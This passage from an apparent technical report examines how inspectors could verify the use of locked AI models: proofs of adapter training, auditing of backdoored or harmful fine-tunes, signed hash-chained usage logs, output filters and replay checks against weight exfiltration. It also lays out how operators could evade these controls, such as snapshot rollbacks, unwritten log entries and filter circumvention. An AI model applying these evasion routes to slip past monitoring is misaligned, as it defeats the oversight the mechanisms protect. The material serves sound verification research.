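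Evidence about serving identifies the adapter but not how the operator made it. To establish that, an inspector also needs hashes of the training data and the training code, including its settings. In Jin and colleagues' system, the provider publishes the base model's hash and commits to further hashes as training proceeds. The customer later picks random blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps, and a protected environment recomputes them from the declared data and settings. If 5 per cent of the blocks were false and the customer checked 50, they would have about a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one.

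However, this system does the original training outside the protected environment because it is faster there. For a locked model, that would mean decrypting the weights where the operator could copy them. An agreement would have to require training inside the protected environment as well, and the parties would have to accept slower training.

Cryptographic proofs are an alternative to recomputing blocks. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a way to prove that a whole adapter-training job was done correctly without revealing the weights or the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), generating a proof took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step, and checking it took less than a fifth of a second. At that rate, proving a job of 1,000 steps would take roughly five to nine hours. With either a proof or a spot check, the inspector learns that a declared job was run as declared, but not whether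 the data was harmless or whether the operator secretly ran another job.

### A tuning job that reached too far

Vertex AI also lets customers tune models with custom jobs, which run code the customer supplies. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two flaws the team found by testing its own projects.

The first flaw was that custom jobs ran under a Google-managed account whose default permissions allowed far more than tuning required. From inside a job, the researchers could create, read, change and delete any of the project's storage, and read every table in its BigQuery databases. They also downloaded restricted software images from Google's internal repositories. An attacker would have needed only permission to create a custom job.

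The second flaw let a malicious model copy the other models deployed in the same project. These included large language model adapters, which Google's control panel did not let customers export. Unit 42 does not report copying any base language model.

Google fixed both flaws, as SC Media also reported, but neither account explains how. Other parts of Vertex AI also had excessive default permissions. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes an AI agent whose default account could read all the storage in a customer's project. In response, Google revised its documentation and advised customers to supply their own restricted account. BeyondMachines' *Google Vertex AI Flaws Allow Low-Privileged Users to Hijack Service Agents* reports that the security company XM Cyber found two similar problems, and that Google considers the affected services to be working as intended.

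For in-place misuse, the ability to change files is more worrying than the risk of theft that Unit 42 emphasised. Someone with that ability could replace another team's training data or finished adapter, and the tuning service might keep running normally. Hashes would expose the change only if someone had recorded them beforehand and the service checked them at loading.

In a locked facility, custom jobs would be riskier still, because a customer's code would run beside the decrypted weights. A safer tuning service would accept only data and run fixed training code that the inspector had reviewed.

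### Auditing the finished model

Customers can still use such a service to teach a model forbidden behaviour through the training data. In *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) concluded that screening training examples one at a time is a fundamentally limited defence against this misuse. Other researchers have tried auditing the whole fine-tuning job, including the finished model.

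Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 to audit fine-tuning jobs. The agent could read the training data, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It could also write code and adapt the test to anything suspicious in the data. It then gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10.

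The researchers used eight harmful fine-tunes, all of which had passed content filters, and five harmless ones. They audited each fine-tune 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of more than 1,400 audits. With all the tools, the agent flagged the model in 56.2 per cent of audits of harmful fine-tunes, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms |
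|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard harm test | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Training data and questions, with another agent reviewing ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% |
| Training data, questions and adapted harm test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

An inspector who could only question the models would have caught almost nothing. Some of the harmful models misbehaved only when a request contained a trigger phrase or was encoded, and the agent had to discover this from the training data. An agreement should therefore give auditors access to that data, even if all of it has to stay inside a protected environment.

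The false-alarm rate is based on only five harmless models, so it could be quite different for the variety of adapters that a real service handles. Some of the alarms were also reasonable, because harmless training can weaken safeguards by accident. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, which an inspector might well want to know.

Suppose a facility registers 1,000 adapters a year, ten of them harmful. At the published rates, the audit would catch five or six of the ten and raise about ten false alarms. Examining those 16 or so adapters closely is manageable, but repeated attempts are harder to deal with. If each audit is independent, someone who submits three harmful adapters has an 82 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Failed submissions therefore need consequences. A newer auditing agent might do much better, since Claude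 Sonnet 4 is far behind the models of late 2026, but people trying to hide harmful training have newer models too.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed an audit that does not need the training data. They made hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter that makes any version describe what it has learned. An auditor can attach this adapter to an unfamiliar version and ask about its behaviour.

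They tested the method on nine models that answered harmful requests only in code. It identified the hidden behaviour in 57.8 per cent of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine. Each attempt allowed five guesses, so the figure isn't comparable with the 56.2 per cent that Egler and colleagues reported.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the method often describes behaviour that a model does not have. On two models trained to hide their abilities, 33.0 per cent of the answers mentioned behaviour of that kind, but so did 15.8 per cent of the answers from models without it. The method is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for proving a violation.

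The method can also fail if someone is able to rewrite the whole model, because they can put it into a mathematically equivalent form that no longer fits the audit adapter. Requiring the base model to match a fixed hash should make this much harder, because they could then change only a small adapter, which leaves little room for such a rewrite.

In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine only the change in the weights, without prompting the model or looking at its training data. They train some reference adapters to comply with harmful requests and others to refuse them or do ordinary tasks. They then describe an unknown adapter as a mixture of the harmful and harmless references. If the best fit uses an amount h of the harmful reference and n of the harmless one, the score is h / (h + n).

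When 5 per cent of the training examples were harmful, the weights-only method scored a harmful adapter higher than a harmless one about 99.5 per cent of the time. In *CANARY* (2026), tests of a model's outputs first detected harmful training when harmful examples made up 7.5 per cent of the data. The weights-only method did badly on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger. It scored a backdoored adapter higher than a harmless one only 23 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding references for that type of backdoor raised this to 72 per cent.

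A protected environment could run this test and release only the score, which would suit an operator worried about commercial secrets. But Bao and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest ones. The reference adapters must also come from the same base model, and the method needed about four to eight of each kind to work well. To prepare the test, someone would therefore have to deliberately fine-tune the locked model on harmful material, then keep others from using those adapters.

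Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which compares fine-tuned models with their base model, reports about 0.21 hours on one H100 chip per audit once the base model's outputs are stored. At that rate, a thousand audits would take 210 of the 7.2 million accelerator-hours available each month at the example facility. Larger models would take longer to audit, but the facility has ample capacity.

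### Registering adapters

An agreement could require the operator to register, hash and test every adapter before loading it. The procedure might work like this:

1. The operator trains the adapter with an approved training program that accepts only data. The key service logs each time it opens the weights for that program.
2. The program signs a record with the hashes of the base model, training data, training code and settings, and finished adapter with its scaling factor.
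3. An audit runs inside a protected environment and sends the inspector the result.
4. If the result is acceptable, the inspector signs the adapter's hash.
5. The serving program checks the adapter's bytes in protected memory, loads it only if the inspector has signed that hash, and reports each load.

Red Hat recommends similar steps for ordinary companies, including pinning each adapter to a specific hash, signing a record of its origin and testing it with adversarial prompts before release.

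The secret fine-tuning at the example facility used 64 accelerators. Each machine held eight, so the key service would have unlocked the weights for the training program on at least eight machines, and the inspector would have asked which registered adapter the training had produced. The serving program would not have loaded an unregistered adapter.

| Who | Could they evade the rule? |
|---|---|
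| A customer of the tuning service | Yes, if a harmful adapter passes the audit |
| An employee who puts an unregistered adapter in storage | No, because its hash has no signature |
| An intruder who controls only the host machine | No, because a replaced file fails the hash check |
| Someone who exploits a flaw in the serving program | Yes, by altering the weights directly in memory |
| An operator who controls the approved list or the key-release policy | Yes, by approving the adapter or a program without the check |
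| An operator who needs the inspector's signature for both | Only with a flaw, or a training function that the inspector missed |
| Anyone with an unencrypted copy of the model from before the lock | Yes, on other hardware |

Comparing a sample of the running model's outputs with those of the registered model might reveal an adapter that someone added through a flaw. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) studies tests of this kind.

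The rule applies to training, so it does little to stop a customer from misusing a properly registered adapter. The engineering firm could register one that finds faults in electrical control systems, submit honest training data and pass the audit. Its employee could then use it to look for faults in a foreign company's network.

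## Signed records of what a model was used for

The engineering firm's adapter passed its audit, so the only evidence of how the employee later used it would be a record of the employee's questions and the model's answers. As with Ray's log, an inspector could not accept a copy from whoever controls the system without checking it. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls such records self-certifying. Amazon's logging service CloudTrail adds hashes to its logs, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) objects that customers still have to trust Amazon, so the hashes don't help if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

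### Five entries

A trustworthy usage record needs several protections at once. The approved program writes each entry inside the protected environment, so the host cannot change it first. The entry contains the caller's identity, the model and adapter versions, the request and the answer. The program then calculates

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash and H is the hash function. *Mandato* (2026), a system for logging AI agents' actions, uses nearly the same formula. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces such chains back to the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta, who used them to timestamp documents.

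The program signs the result with a key that never leaves the environment. It numbers the entry with a counter that cannot run backwards, and sends the number and hash to an outside log that the operator does not control. Five entries might look like this, with shortened hashes:

| Entry | Request | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise a safety manual | 0000 | 3f2a |
| 2 | Convert a parts list into a table | 3f2a | 91c0 |
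| 3 | Check the firm's own firewall settings | 91c0 | b7d4 |
| 4 | Plan a break-in at a foreign electricity company | b7d4 | 5e18 |
| 5 | Translate a letter | 5e18 | c236 |

If the operator deletes entry 4, the numbers jump from 3 to 5, and entry 5 refers to a hash, 5e18, that no remaining entry has. The operator could renumber entry 5 as entry 4 and link it to entry 3, but that would change its hash. It would then need a new signature, which only the approved program can make. Even someone who had stolen the signing key could not change the outside log, which still lists five entries, the last with the hash c236.

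The inspector would therefore know that an entry was missing and roughly when the program wrote it. The inspector could not recover the text from the hash but, as with the standing instructions, could use it to detect any harmless text the operator offered as a substitute.

The outside log matters most when someone cuts off the end of the record. If the operator deletes entries 4 and 5, the first three still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening AI-designed genomes, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. To detect the cut, a verifier must get the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source.

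The counter protects against a different trick. Suppose the operator saves a snapshot of the virtual machine after entry 3, lets the program answer the forbidden request, and then restores the snapshot. The restored program has no trace of the request, so it records the letter as a correctly signed entry 4. If the program reports to the outside log only once an hour, the operator could do all this between two reports. A counter kept outside the virtual machine would already have used the number 4, so the letter would become entry 5, leaving a gap where entry 4 should be.

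Google has built something similar for a system that analyses how people use AI features on their phones. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system keeps its running state and decryption keys in the same database, which is copied across several protected environments. Anyone who clears the state by restarting the database also destroys the keys. If a locked model's key service kept its usage counter this way, the operator could not reset the counter without losing the key to the weights.

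None of these protections helps if the program never writes entry 4. The program would then record the letter as entry 4, linked to entry 3. The outside log would list four entries and every signature would be valid, so the inspector would see nothing wrong. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) likewise explains that signed ledgers protect records the server wrote correctly, but don't prevent an attacker from making it write incorrect ones. An inspector therefore has to review the code that writes the entries, and needs separate evidence, such as network traffic, that no request bypassed that code.

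An inspector can check one entry without seeing the others if the program arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. The program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash covers them all. To prove that one entry belongs to a record of a million, the operator supplies that entry and about 20 hashes, which total about 640 bytes.

The operator can also delete old text and keep the hashes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends this where a company must delete records but still wants to verify the rest. An inspector who visits every 90 days could then confirm that a 60-day-old entry existed, but could not read it.

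### Attested receipts

Two current proposals cover parts of such a system. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft is not a standard, and it expires within six months unless its author renews it.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) defines a receipt as a small signed file that a program issues after each answer. The program creates the signing key inside the protected environment, and the hardware includes the public key, or a hash that covers it, in the attestation. A receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones, and Tsyrulnikov states openly which of them a reader can check.

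| Field | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|
| Model hash | Compare it with the registered model's hash |
| Request and answer hashes | Recompute them from the original text |
| Software measurements | Compare them with the hardware-signed attestation |
| Time, sequence number, policy version | No independent check: the program supplies them |

The request and answer hashes identify two pieces of text, but they do not prove that the declared model produced the answer from the request. The model hash identifies a set of files, but the inspector has to examine the program to know that it loaded those files. The record also has no field that identifies the caller, so an agreement that limits who may use a model would need to add one.

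The sequence number is also weaker than the counter described above. It resets whenever the program restarts, and validators should not reject a receipt because of a gap in the numbers. Tsyrulnikov states that receipts alone cannot show that none are missing. A timestamping log would not detect a receipt that nobody submitted. Possible additions include mandatory submission and counters that only go up.

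Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has built a demonstration that issues and checks receipts. It worked on three cloud platforms in February 2026, including one with NVIDIA H100 chips. The receipts cover only the processor, so the H100's security mode needs a separate check. The demonstration verifies the whole link between a receipt and the hardware only on Amazon's platform. On the other two, the signing key and the receipt refer to different attestations, and Tsyrulnikov counts those receipts only as a signed log.

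The IETF lists Tsyrulnikov's draft, now in its July 2026 version, as work in progress. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another IETF draft, lists several rival designs that overlap with it. An agreement signed now therefore could not rely on an established format.

### Permission to release an answer

A receipt describes an answer the program has already produced, and the caller can still get the answer if the receipt is missing. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) cites Tsyrulnikov's draft and proposes an earlier check. Its central principle is "Computation is not authority to release".

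The proposal concerns model extraction, in which someone collects a model's outputs to build an imitation. The most useful outputs for this reveal more than ordinary answers do, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible word. In the design, the model computes such an output inside the protected environment, where it is held as a "candidate release". A validator checks the requester, the destination, the type of output, the current policy and how much the requester has already received. If the release is allowed, the validator deducts one unit from the requester's allowance. The last controlled exit, which Das calls the "finality sink", then verifies the permission and lets the output through.

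Das gives the example of a business partner who may receive 100 of these detailed outputs. If the counter is at 99 when a request arrives, the validator raises it to 100 and the output leaves. The model may still compute output 101, but the exit blocks it. If the partner restores an old snapshot in which ordinary software counts only 20 releases, the protected counter still reads 100. Reusing the permission for release 100 also fails, and if two requests arrive when only one release remains, only one succeeds.

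The same gate could guard against unwritten entries by holding each answer until the outside log had acknowledged the matching entry. That way, the firm's employee could not receive the break-in plan without leaving a record. Das does not propose this, but it follows from combining the two drafts. It would slow every answer by at least one exchange with the log, and a log outage would stop the service. The safeguard would also fail if an answer could leave another way, such as through a debugging tool or a direct transfer to another chip. Das treats any such uncontrolled path as a failure of the design.

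Das does not try to restrict ordinary answers, which would include a break-in plan. A gate can easily enforce a limit of 100 outputs, but to block forbidden advice, the validator would have to judge content. The draft also describes only an architecture and defines no message format or protocol. Das, who describes himself as an independent inventor, has a financial interest in the draft. *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (2026), filed with the IETF on 31 August, names him as the patent holder or applicant.

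### Earlier attempts to put usage rules in hardware

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and the security company Mithril built a working gate of this kind for a small model, COVIDNet. Mithril's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a custodian who owns the model and a borrower who runs it on their own machines. The model ran inside an Intel protected environment. Before each request, the program checked with the custodian's server that the user had queries left. The custodian could track the borrower's usage, grant more queries, or stop the model by shutting down the server.

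The demonstration showed that an owner can enforce a quota on someone else's hardware. But it ran on an ordinary processor and counted requests without assessing their content. The engineering firm's 300 questions about a power company would have used as much of the quota as 300 questions about its own pumps. It is also hard to ask a state to accept the off-switch, because whoever holds it can stop the service for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

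Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would build rules into AI hardware. The idea appeared in a memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), and a series of reports developed it further. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure reveals physical tampering or disables the chip when it occurs. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. The parties could update the rules only with approval from enough of the stakeholders they had named in advance.

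In April 2025 most of this was still a design. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which measured power use at high resolution, and list the enclosure, the processor and the automated checks as future projects. They wanted deployment by 2027, but estimated that new accelerators with the parts built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Parts added to existing chips could arrive sooner, though an attacker might detach them more easily.

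FlexHEG could record an accelerator's operations in great detail. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, which comes to 259 terabytes a month at the example facility. These records would help an inspector find secret training. The text of a million requests and answers, at 12 kilobytes per pair, would take up 12 gigabytes and be far more useful for enforcing the cyber ban. An inspector can't tell from a list of matrix multiplications whose network a user wants to enter.

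Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that such hardware could also prevent misuse by enforcing specific guardrails. The hardware could ensure that a filter runs, but somebody still has to write a filter that can distinguish permitted from forbidden use.

### Permitted or forbidden

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves a filter was part of producing an answer. The protected program passes each request and answer through a published filter and attaches a signed attestation. The system detected every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the attestation or the answer, and made responses about 34 per cent slower on average. The protected program called a filter model hosted on an outside service, but a locked facility would need to run that model inside.

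The filter was much less reliable than the proof. In a set of chat messages, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the safe ones. The researchers warn against presenting their proof as evidence of safety, partly because a dishonest operator can study the published filter and find ways around it.

Suppose the example facility answers a million requests a month, including 300 forbidden ones from the firm's employee. At those rates, the filter would flag 162 of the 300 along with about 110,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 680 would be correct. Llama Guard 3 is a small, general-purpose filter, and a cyber-misuse classifier built on a current model should do much better. But even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the harmless flags would outnumber the 162 correct ones by about six to one.

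Counting flags by customer would help if the firm sent only those 300 requests, because 54 per cent of its traffic would be flagged, against 11 per cent for a typical customer. If it also sent 10,000 harmless requests, its rate would fall to about 12.3 per cent. Flag rates probably vary among ordinary customers by more than that 1.3-point difference.

Some requests are hard to classify even for an expert. A firm may ask a model to "find the weak points in this control system" if the firm owns the system, but not if a foreign power company does, and the usage record doesn't show who owns it. An employee could also divide an attack into small tasks that each look like maintenance. The classifier should therefore have a third category, "unclear", and the inspector would need a way to follow up on those cases.

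### Who may read the record

The obvious way to find out what a model was used for is to read the requests sent to it, but users may have been promised that nobody would. NVIDIA's architecture, as described earlier, leaves the logs with the customer and keeps them from the model provider. Google designed its Private AI Compute service so that users' data is "not available to anyone other than the user". An inspector from a rival state would be especially unwelcome, because the requests might contain a hospital's patient files and a manufacturer's designs, as well as any break-in plans, which the inspector's own government might find useful.

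One solution is to run the classifier inside the protected environment and release only totals. Google already does this for its Recorder app. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains that a small language model sorts users' transcripts into topics inside the environment. The system then adds random noise to the totals so they reveal almost nothing about any one person. Anyone can inspect the published code, and Cheu and colleagues note that a phone checks a public log for the approved processing steps before it uploads anything.

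Unfortunately, the noise makes a lone violator hard to detect. The strength of the protection depends on a number called ε, and Lagzdin and Ramage report an ε of 1 for each user. With a standard form of noise at that setting, and each user counted once, an inspector might raise the alarm whenever the reported number of violators exceeds three. The alarm would sound 2.5 per cent of the time with no violators and only 6.8 per cent of the time with one. An inspector could tell from noised totals that thousands of people were misusing a model, but could almost never detect misuse by one engineering firm.

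Exact counts for each customer would expose more violators but would also reveal something about every customer. The counts would also include all the classifier's errors. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the old logs and running improved classifiers over them later. To stay hidden, a violator would then have to evade future classifiers as well as the current one. This works only if the facility keeps the text, which many customers would resist.

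Disclosure on challenge keeps the record sealed until someone has a reason to open part of it. Petrie and Aarne compare this to an aircraft's black box, and suggest giving regulators access after a delay, when commercial secrets have lost some of their value. If a power company reported a break-in on 12 March, the inspector could ask for the operator's entries from the previous two weeks and check them against the outside log. Short entries can be guessed from their hashes, because anyone holding the hash of a one-word answer can try "yes" and "no" until one matches. Tsyrulnikov suggests adding a secret random value to the text before hashing it, which the operator would have to give the inspector along with the text.

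Challenges miss violations that nobody suspects. The inspector could open entries at random instead, but if 300 requests in a million are forbidden, a sample of 1,000 has only a 26 per cent chance of including at least one. A sample of 10,000 raises that to 95 per cent, but about 9,997 of those entries would be harmless private requests.

A trusted third party could read every entry and report only violations. Human readers can weigh context that a classifier lacks, but reading a million entries at one minute each would take about 104 people working full time for a month. The readers could also leak what they read or come under pressure from one side. For international agreements, Petrie and Aarne doubt that all parties would trust any single organisation with that much access.

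| Arrangement | How a violation could escape | How a harmless user could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Noised totals | The noise hides a single violator | Very little, because totals name nobody |
| Counts for each customer | The classifier misses requests, or heavy traffic hides them | False alarms cast suspicion on the customer |
| Disclosure on challenge | Nobody has a reason to ask, or the text is gone | A mistaken challenge exposes private requests |
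| Trusted third party | Readers overlook it or one side corrupts them | A reader leaks the contents |

The best arrangement probably combines these methods. The classifier would report counts for each customer, an unusual count would justify a challenge limited to that customer's entries, and a small panel chosen by both sides would read those entries on the operator's premises. This would have a fair chance of catching the engineering firm without opening the hospital's records. The agreement would also have to treat an unexplained refusal as a breach. Otherwise the operator could refuse every challenge that would expose a violation.

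## Re-running a sample of outputs to check the record

A signed usage record can be intact even if a different model, or the declared one with an unregistered adapter, produced the answers. An inspector can test for this by re-running a request on a separate, trusted server and comparing the results.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposed such a check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (November 2025). They designed it to catch an attacker who had taken over the serving machines and was smuggling out the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. Misusing a model in place is a different problem, so only some of their results apply to it.

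### How a replay works

A language model generates one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the serving program draws one at random, favouring those with high scores. A starting value called a seed determines all the random numbers used in these draws, so running the same model with the same request and seed should produce the same tokens.

A replay is possible only if the record contains the seed, the sampling settings and the software version as well as the request, the answer and the model version. In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, a verification server picks entries at random and reruns them with a trusted copy of the model and code. The security team then investigates any large discrepancy.

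The verification server feeds the request and the recorded answer through the model together, which gives it the scores at every position in one pass. It then applies the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the model would have produced at each point, given the recorded text so far. It does not generate a new answer, because a single different token near the start could change everything after it.

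### Why honest runs differ

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them affects the result. If a computer keeps three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. An accelerator may change the order of its additions depending on how many other requests it is handling, and different chips and software use different orders. The model's scores for possible next tokens therefore vary slightly between runs, which can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied.

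Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers as a branching tree. About 95 per cent of the points in the tree had only one continuation, and nearly all the rest had two. When they repeated this with a small Llama model on their own machine, 99.8 per cent of the points had only one continuation, so most of the variation in the hosted model probably came from the conditions it ran under.

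Special software can remove much of this variation if the hardware, model and serving program all stay the same. An inspector could then require identical tokens. But data centres often mix chips and software, so a practical check usually has to tolerate small differences.

### An example with three tokens

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a way to score these differences, called Token-DiFR. It suits programs such as vLLM, which add a random number to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. For token i, the total is

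zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·uᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score, uᵢ is the random number from the seed and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the randomness counts. If v is the token the verification server would choose and c is the token in the record, the difference is

d = z_v − z_c.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, the temperature is 1, and the verification server calculates these totals:

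| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total | d if the record has this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| valve | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 0 |
| pump | 1.50 | 0.58 | 2.08 | 0.02 |
| pipe | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The server would choose "valve". If the record has "pump", rounding could explain it, because the original machine would have chosen "pump" if that word's score had come out 0.03 higher. "Pipe" would be much harder to explain by rounding. In honest runs of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, about 99.9 per cent of tokens had a difference of 0.15 or less.

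Without the seed, "pipe" would not look suspicious, because the model's scores give it a 9 per cent chance, or about one run in 11. Knowing the seed narrows the options to one correct token and one near-tie.

A single large difference proves little, because honest runs occasionally produce one. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap extreme values and average the differences over many tokens.

### Tests on altered systems

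Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens for each set-up. In most of the honest set-ups, at least 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. They then changed one thing at a time.

One of the changes was 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model needs less memory. With batches of 300 tokens from the largest model, a quantized batch scored higher than an honest one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. When false alarms were limited to at most 1 per cent of batches, detection scored 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The check needs a few paragraphs of text because the quantized model still chose the expected token about 93 per cent of the time.

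The check exposed a wrong seed within about 100 tokens. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was much harder to detect in the largest model. A few thousand tokens were enough when the serving and verification machines matched, but when the honest comparison runs came from two kinds of chip, the standard score did no better than chance at the 1 per cent limit, even with 10,000 tokens. An operator that wants to avoid detection therefore has a reason to declare as varied a set of machines as it can, so an agreement should specify a few fixed configurations.

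Rinberg and colleagues used the same kind of score on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They counted how many different tokens the check would accept at each position, rather than trying to guess a thief's method. A thief can convey nothing at a position where the check accepts only one token, and at most one bit where it accepts two.

For the 30-billion-parameter model, this limited the information that someone could hide in the outputs to less than 0.5 per cent, which would make theft more than 200 times slower. A one-terabyte model that could otherwise be stolen in a day would take over 200 days to steal. The paper is inconsistent about the share of honest tokens that the check would wrongly flag, giving a rate below 1 per cent in its abstract and 0.01 per cent in its list of contributions. In a million honest tokens, the first rate would allow up to 10,000 false flags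 and the second would produce about 100.

The slowdown hardly affects in-place misuse, which moves far less data than theft does. The underlying token comparison is more useful to an inspector.

### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left open how a security team should combine the results from many tokens, since an attacker might concentrate the activity on one user or spread it across thousands. In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr proposed an answer in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*.

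In tests of four models, honest runs differed from the replay in only 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of tokens. But between 41 and 87 per cent of complete answers contained at least one difference, so flagging every difference would be useless. The method also takes into account how close the two most likely tokens were, because a difference is more suspicious when the verification server rated one token as clearly more likely.

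The method keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the total by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 if it doesn't, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly the method reacts.

Suppose q is 5 per cent and λ is 4. A suspicious answer multiplies the evidence by 4.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the service is honest, these effects cancel out on average. If an altered model produces a suspicious answer one time in four, the evidence grows by a factor of about 2.5 every four answers and passes the alarm level of 200 after about 24 answers.

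The full method runs seven such totals, each with a different definition of a suspicious difference, and averages them. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent, however long monitoring continues. This would suit an inspector who has to watch a facility for years and whose false accusations could damage the agreement.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each test. When the thief did not know the seed, the method caught every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed was much harder to catch. On one model, the method caught none of these thieves at any rate tested, because that model's honest runs were noisier and made theft harder to detect.

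They also tried raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' classifier labelled dangerous. The alarm went off in at least 98 per cent of honest streams and missed every thief who did not know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended this use, but the result shows why an inspector needs a rule for combining the evidence.

The 1 per cent limit holds only while the mix of requests, the model and the serving software stay as they were when the inspector measured the honest error rate. A new group of customers or a software update may require a new measurement. The inspector must also be sure that the operator was honest during the measurement. If the operator was already using an altered model, the differences in its outputs would be counted as normal.

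### Adapters and hidden instructions

The three studies tested replay against hidden information, quantization and faulty sampling, but not against a fine-tuned model. The best direct evidence on fine-tuning comes from methods that compare a service's outputs with those of a trusted copy without using the seed.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, trained adapters for two small models on 500 examples, with some adapters trained on harmless data and others on harmful data. For each of 100 prompts, their test compared one answer from the fine-tuned model with 100 answers from the original model. It detected a change within the first pass through the training data.

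In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent a service the single letter "x" and checked whether the probabilities of the next token had shifted. This could detect one step of ordinary fine-tuning, but adapters were hard to detect with any method they tried. In one small model, 256 steps of adapter training moved the weights only about as far as one step of ordinary training.

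These results are compatible because Chauvin and colleagues tested adapters that changed the model only very slightly. They used a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, 100 times smaller than Zhu and colleagues did, and they chose ordinary chat data so that the change would be hard to detect. An adapter trained strongly enough to change a model's behaviour should be easier to find, and the operator in the earlier example would be unlikely to spend three days on 64 accelerators for a negligible change.

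Replay has an advantage over test prompts because it examines answers that real users received. A tester may never think to try the phrase that triggers a backdoored adapter. If the record includes an answer to a request with that phrase, replaying the answer with the base model should show the difference. The inspector would still have to group the results by customer or machine, because a few altered answers would barely change the overall average.

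Replay should also expose unrecorded standing instructions, because the verification server would run the request without them. Karvonen and colleagues found some evidence for this in a November 2025 audit of five public services offering the same Llama model. Two services whose answers differed noticeably from the reference were using an older prompt format and older standing instructions, which probably explained much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues also reliably detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safeguards.

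| What happened at the facility | Likely result of a replay |
|---|---|
| Another model, or a compressed copy, answered | Clear differences within hundreds or thousands of tokens |
| Someone changed the sampling settings | Differences, though small changes may escape |
| Someone added unrecorded instructions | Differences wherever the instructions affected the answer |
| Someone added an undeclared adapter | Probably differences, if it noticeably changed the answer |
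| The declared model answered a forbidden request | A normal match |
| The program left the request out of the record | No entry to replay |

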